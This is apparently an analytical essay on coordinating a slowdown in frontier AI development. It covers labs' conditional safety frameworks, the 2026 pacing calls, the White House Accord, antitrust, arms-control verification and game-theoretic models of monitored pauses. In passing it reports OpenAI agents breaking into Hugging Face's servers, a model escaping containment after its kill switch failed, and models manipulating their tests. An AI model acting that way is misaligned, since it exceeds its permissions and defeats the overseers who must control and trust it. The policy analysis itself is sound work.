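Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't match them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition: the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

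Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger level without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it both was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

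A company's promise to keep its safeguards only if rivals keep theirs can deter those rivals from dropping them, just as the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But companies can retaliate by mistake. Suppose five companies make such promises, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that the others wrongly conclude that a given company has abandoned its safeguards. The chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent in a year and 54 percent within three years. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts and announce the change should make such mistakes less likely.

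Anthropic's condition could also fail because companies don't know how strong one another's unreleased models are. Two companies could each believe that the other was leading, and then neither would delay.

OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 Charter. It would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes, OpenAI also expressed concern in the Charter that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. But OpenAI itself would judge how close a rival was and whether their values were similar, so no outsider could show that it was time for OpenAI to stop competing.

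### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Its model Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems, according to Scientific American. Anthropic did not stop, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. The legal website Lawfare agreed that such a pause would accomplish little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic thought a meaningful slowdown would take several well-resourced labs in several countries.

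The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that senior executives at competing companies signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

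None of the signatories promised to slow down, so the statement mattered mainly as shared information. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying these dangers in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought an extra year or two with current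 models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Evaluators make it more likely that somebody sees a breach, but they don't by themselves slow any company down.

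Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had all joined the call by the following Monday, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. It was much less clear what they had agreed to. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had no standard for what counts as paced development. Such a standard might limit what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or the share of resources that goes into building new models instead of running current ones. Until the companies chose a standard, nobody could show that any of them had broken its commitment.

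### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
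- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking the accord. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator might therefore see a breach that rivals and the public never hear about, which would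 leave C, the cost of being caught, close to zero.

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the question of who audits the auditors leaves a loophole. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports her concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and those factories cut their pollution. Testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client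 could probably misreport results more easily.

### What the companies did next

By 28 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, cites both releases as evidence that the companies don't mean what they say. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

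The September releases are weak evidence of bad faith, since the companies had almost certainly trained those models before Amodei's essay appeared. Releases are also an imperfect measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because it could release many small improvements while holding back its strongest model, or release nothing while racing internally. Amodei had said that pacing wouldn't mean halting training. Still, after more than two months, there is no public evidence of a general slowdown among the companies whose leaders had called for one.

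Their behaviour did change in some ways. TechSpot also reported in September that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu. Anthropic gave METR access in October, and OpenAI began its own, more restricted pilot with outside evaluators in November. The Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI its own reason to bring in evaluators, so the pilot can't be attributed entirely to Anthropic's example.

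The practice that spread takes a company little time. A limit on speed would delay each company far more, and none had accepted a limit that outsiders could check. This fits what Barrett says about governments and voluntary sacrifice.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Any company may slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, but a deal to slow down together could count as a cartel. A concern for safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

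On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. The companies' continued releases make it harder to argue that they had a working cartel, but the suit could discourage the detailed talks they would need to agree on a standard.

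The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Guidance carries less of that risk, but it also protects companies less, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses over talks that regulators had said they wouldn't challenge.

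Sharing safety research, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends, carries less legal risk because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Since 1984, Congress has limited the antitrust damages that registered joint research ventures can face. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors to petition the government, even to reduce competition. Sharing research doesn't slow the race, but a law could do so by imposing the common rule that the companies may not lawfully agree on among themselves.

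### Amodei's proposal for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also give the government power to block risky training and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

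If a company needs four months to build each generation of models and uses each to build the next, it produces three generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut that to about two. The effect would be smaller if the company kept working with the older model during the wait, or called each new model only slightly stronger than the last. A regulator would therefore need a test for "much stronger" and access to models that nobody outside the company has seen.

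The prospects for a law are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been received coldly outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders want legislation, take control of Congress in January 2027 but could face resistance from the White House. Lawmakers also move slowly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

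### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. A slowdown could also help the companies already ahead stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

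Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to letting Anthropic set the terms while it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks commercial competition between unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. The accord that Sacks welcomed also carries a risk of capture, because the largest companies meet under it to write the standards.

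Some details of the November plan don't fit the charge of capture well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The wait before using a stronger model would also affect the company with the strongest model first. Exempting small developers would spare newcomers much of the burden, at least until they approached the frontier.

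The companies' motives don't show whether the rule would reduce the risk, because a common rule like the one in Gan's model could help both the incumbents and the public. The charge of regulatory capture is most useful as a reason to examine who drafts the thresholds and who is exempt from them.

### How few people would have to agree

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions the common belief that coordinating to limit AI risk is extremely hard. She notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge danger while they race to build it, and asks what exactly would stop them if the four met and decided they wanted a mutual pause. They are rich and powerful, and one of them has won a world team championship at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She thinks they could win over the other people they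 needed and work out verification. Those people would include China's leader, but Grace asks whether he is really beyond reason or incentives.

The small number of leaders helps her case, because each additional person whose consent is needed could block the deal. Each leader would also be more likely to agree if he knew the others would.

The events of September nearly tested part of her argument. All four men publicly supported slowing down within days, so getting them to express a common wish was indeed easy. They still had no standard, no agreed way to check compliance and no government backing, which Leicht and Singer consider necessary. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering, although Singer thinks its position could change. Leicht adds that not every leading American company supported slowing down, and that if one major developer refused, the risk would be almost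 as great.

Grace's short essay leaves out the directors, investors and others who can replace or overrule a chief executive, as well as the companies that would catch up during a pause. It also assumes that the four would want to pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If he means this, disagreement about whether to pause is at least part of the obstacle, and a private meeting might not resolve it.

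Gan finds that one lab's restraint brings only 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule. Grace wants all the leading developers to stop together, and Gan's finding strengthens the case for such an agreement. But Gan's calculation leaves out anything the lab might do to persuade its rivals or change the law.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on influencing rival companies. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that to lead by example, Anthropic must itself race towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed.

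Recruits may reward a company for admitting evaluators, but it is less clear that they would reward one for falling behind. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed law. If Anthropic waited 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and its rivals did the same, that would be much better evidence for his strategy than the spread of evaluators.

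## Verified agreements between rival states

An American law limiting the pace of AI development would not bind developers in China. Slowing development in both countries would take an agreement between their governments, which no court would have the authority to enforce. Each government would have to verify the other's compliance itself, and rival states have seldom given each other enough access to do that.

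### Why arms control is rare

Two states that arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, so both could gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because the monitoring that assures a rival that a state is complying also shows the rival where that state is weak. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reassure one side but not so much that it endangers the other, and often no level of monitoring does both.

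Suppose a state has ten military sites and could hide a weapons programme at any one of them. Its rival will sign an agreement only if inspectors have a 70 percent chance of finding such a programme, so they must visit seven sites. If the rival could win a war once it knew the layout of six, the state can't allow seven visits, so the two can't reach an agreement even if both want one. They could reach one if inspectors were able to check a site without learning its layout.

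Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's three cases, destroyed most of its banned weapons after losing the Gulf War in 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear them. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces in 1998. His secrecy helped convince Washington that he still had the weapons. The other two cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together the three account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this doesn't prove that the same trade-off blocked agreement everywhere else.

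### From the Baruch Plan to New START

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and send inspectors to look for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections afterwards. Inspectors travelling freely through Soviet territory would also have found factories that American bombers could target, at a time when only the United States had the bomb. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before and would probably have refused any plan that left him without one, so inspection may not have been the decisive obstacle.

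Later negotiators had more success when they limited things that each side could see from outside. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered explosions in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit warheads, partly because satellites couldn't count them and partly because the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and wanted to keep its advantage. Both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile.

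On-site inspections finally began in the late 1980s. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 inspections a year each. An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers hid their design. This is roughly the solution in the ten-site example, because inspectors could check the number of warheads while learning little else.

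US and Russian inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, although both governments said they would keep to its limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did, while President Trump called for a new treaty. Both countries can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but neither has a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles, many of which could carry more warheads than they do.

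### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. If both objections were right, countries would have exposed secrets without gaining assurance that others were complying.

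The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspections work under "managed access", which lets a plant cover sensitive equipment and shut down computers while still showing that it isn't making weapons. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

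The technologies account for part of the difference. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and large plants, while a biological programme can start from a vial and use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory. AI resembles both, because training the largest models takes enormous buildings full of chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief could carry out on a few disks.

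### How long a country has to respond

Finding a breach helps only if there is still time to act on it. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification therefore considered timely countermeasures as well as the collection of evidence. Gan models a pause in AI development between two countries and calls the time left to act on a breach the response window.

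In the main example, both countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. One of them is six months ahead. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. It progresses quickly at first by learning from the leader's work, then slows down as there is less left to learn. The leader has those 12 months to find out and restart its own programme.

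Each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1 if both race. A country whose breakout succeeds gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival races gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts, and the cheat gets 1, as in any race. With q as the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2(1 − q) + 1q ≤ 2.5

or q is at least 32 percent. If monitoring would expose a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

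m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, one finding every 31 months on average is enough. Monitoring at that rate reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 units, but cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than racing, so both are still better off cooperating.

However, chips keep accumulating during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that breaks out in month 24 has 16 times as much as it had at the start and closes the same gap much sooner. As that time shrinks, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring.

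| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain over racing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart, the gain runs out in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

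All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and a fixed 12 months for answering a breakout by the leader. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the dates, but the direction also depends on the assumption that chips keep accumulating. In this model, an agreement that also froze each country's computing power would stop the window from shrinking, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

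### Where the example is too hopeful

Deterrence in the example means only that a country gains nothing on average by cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The example also assumes that the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. If that figure were about 18 percent, the window would start at 7.6 months and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. A 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI put China's total at about a fifth of the American total, so the less favourable case may be closer to the truth.

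The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario the chance is 80 percent. At that level the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

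In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only resources. Gan acknowledges that it leaves out the security a country loses by letting inspectors in, which is Coe and Vaynman's concern. Including this loss would make cooperation end sooner or prevent it altogether.

### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and satellites can spot the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates these sites' electricity use partly from the cooling equipment visible outside.

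Large training runs need sites of this size. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about two months to do that much computation, and 100 would take 16 years. Newer models generally need far more computing power, which makes their training even harder to hide.

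Inspectors could audit a country's declared chips by sampling them. If the country had secretly diverted 1 percent of those chips to a banned project, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip, provided inspectors could tell what each chip had been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer would later have to account for those fingerprints, and inspectors could have part of the training repeated in a secure facility to see whether the results matched. Inspectors would not need to take a copy of the model, much as covers on warheads let them count the warheads without seeing their design.

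*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on projects with thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. A government that wanted an agreement today could count buildings, power lines and declared chips with some confidence, but it would have to trust the other side about much of what happened on those chips.

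Sampling also fails for chips that nobody declares. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, so an inspector who counted every chip in China would still miss some of the computing power they use.

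Smaller projects are even harder to monitor. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would fit in one cabinet. Better algorithms also let projects do more each year within a fixed limit on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a project under the limit could build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power.

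Inspectors cannot check what researchers have worked out in their heads, or prove that a government has no stolen copy of a rival's model. Training is also increasingly hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because much training now consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. An agreement that limited only large training runs could therefore push competition into algorithms and smaller projects, much as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers still allowed both sides to add warheads.

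### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Wu (2026) reports no major breakthroughs in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

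Nobody has publicly explained who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking an escaped AI system's attack on Chinese servers for an American operation. But each government chooses what to report, so neither can use the channel to verify that the other is keeping its promises.

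Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order.

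In public remarks in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to work together on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Neither government has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

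### Why China might refuse to slow down

Many Americans say a slowdown would give China the lead, while some Chinese commentators see it as a way to keep the US ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who see the September call to slow down as an attempt to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says companies whose lead is getting harder to keep "want everyone else to slow down". The article notes that Dario Amodei's essay also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

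A state-run newspaper has its own reasons to put it this way, and the critics' suspicion doesn't show that Amodei's fears are insincere. But they have a point that a pause that froze both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead, whatever its supporters intended. In Gan's model, if the leader could expect 55 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of 50, the last month of cooperation would be month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to break it.

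*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), also starts from the problem that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", most obviously of chips, to get a mutual deal. Suppose such a threat cut China's expected payoff from a race from 1 unit to 0.8, and the United States dropped it once China signed. By Gan's formulas, the response window that cooperation requires would shrink from 6.9 to 6.2 months. The threat helps only if China believes that signing will end it. If American officials want chip controls in any case, as Bessent's remarks suggest, they have less to offer in return. Pressure might also lead China to build its own chips faster, which would leave the United States with less to throttle later.

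### A pact without trust, or without slowing

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, thinks the United States and China can reach agreements on AI without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs that would require them to slow or pause particular kinds of work before a dangerous capability arrives. Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating could become detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, for compliance to make sense.

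Agreeing on the warning signs beforehand would spare the two governments an argument during an emergency. But only a jump in the use of chips would be at all visible from outside. Detecting the others would require access to a company's research or test results, which are the secrets each country most wants to keep.

An international rule can have force without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty behind it, but it lists countries with weak controls. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund found in 2021 that a listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. It would be much harder to put that kind of pressure on the United States or China, because the rest of the world depends on doing business with both.

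In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for cooperation that doesn't require either country to slow down. They write that both have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. This kind of agreement is easier to reach because neither side has to give up speed, and a breach wouldn't give either side a decisive lead. They acknowledge that a country that reports a failure may also reveal a weakness to attackers. Such an agreement could limit the damage from accidents, but it wouldn't slow the race.

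### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026, sets out an ambitious agreement between the United States and China. As Gan describes it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

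Plan A's pause would last 60 months, while cooperation in Gan's main example ends before month 19 of a 36-month pause. The comparison is rough because the pause in Gan's example begins at a much lower level of capability, but it shows how much Plan A would depend on cheap monitoring or on limits to the growth of computing power. The six years of agreement before Plan A's pause would at least give engineers time to build and test the equipment.

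Transparent research is the hardest of these terms to reconcile with security. Openness would make secret work easier to spot, but it would also let the lagging country learn from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months, or about 15 if it learns from the leader half as fast, so faster learning would presumably shorten the catch-up time. The leader would then have less time to respond to any breakout that openness failed to reveal.

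How much safety a pause can provide also depends on what happens afterward. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish can also end the danger from its rival's AI. If it can't, and the rival continues its own development, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another without a treaty. They argue that a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the effort, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would make such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

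The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, based on a guess about how close the rival was. American analysts in the 1950s couldn't count Soviet missile launchers, and progress inside an AI company is harder to observe than a launcher. A state that guessed wrong could attack a project that posed no threat, or wait too long. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on a nuclear-armed rival apply here too.

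Sabotage could nevertheless fill a gap in Gan's model, where the leader can respond to a breakout only by racing again. If a race is too dangerous for that threat to be believable, threatening to disable the cheating state's data centres might work better, provided it didn't start a war.

But threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept. Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power and open its data centres to inspectors. The declaration would look like a list of targets to a government whose rival has threatened to attack those data centres. Moscow must have seen Baruch's proposed inspections in much the same way in 1946. A government under such a threat would have more reason to hide some of its chips or put them underground, where neither inspectors nor saboteurs could easily find them.

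## Estimating tractability when success depends on others

Equipment for inspecting data centres is worth little if the United States and China never sign an agreement that uses it. A funder deciding whether to pay for it has to guess how likely the two countries are to sign, and how much improving the equipment would change that likelihood. A hypothetical case with three AI labs shows how to use guesses like these in an estimate.

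### Three labs and one safety method

Three equally fast labs are racing to build a very powerful AI, and whichever finishes first has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A new safety method halves that chance but slows down any lab that uses it. If all three labs use it, none falls behind, and the risk drops to 10 percent. If one lab uses it alone, its chance of finishing first falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The risk is then 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 20 = 18.3 percent, a drop of only 1.7 percentage points.

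If a lab's chance of finishing first is proportional to its speed, the lone user must be running at 40 percent of its rivals' speed. That also gives the result for two users.

| Labs using the method | Chance that a user finishes first | Risk of disaster | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 18.3% | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 44% | 15.6% | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 10 points |

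The method solves 8 percent of the problem if only one lab uses it, though from the test results alone it would appear to solve half. The third lab to adopt it lowers the risk by 5.6 points, more than three times as much as the first.

A lab that cares only about winning wouldn't use the method. If winning safely is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, a lab that uses the method alone can expect 0.15, compared with 0.27 if it races like the others. When all three labs use the method, each can expect 0.30, but a lab that then dropped it could expect 0.44. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a lab that uses the method alone must be acting on principle or for some benefit outside the race.

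To value a project, a funder can estimate how much it changes the probability of each row in the table:

fall in risk = ΔP₁ × 1.7 + ΔP₂ × 4.4 + ΔP₃ × 10

where ΔP₁ is the change in the probability that exactly one lab uses the method, and so on.

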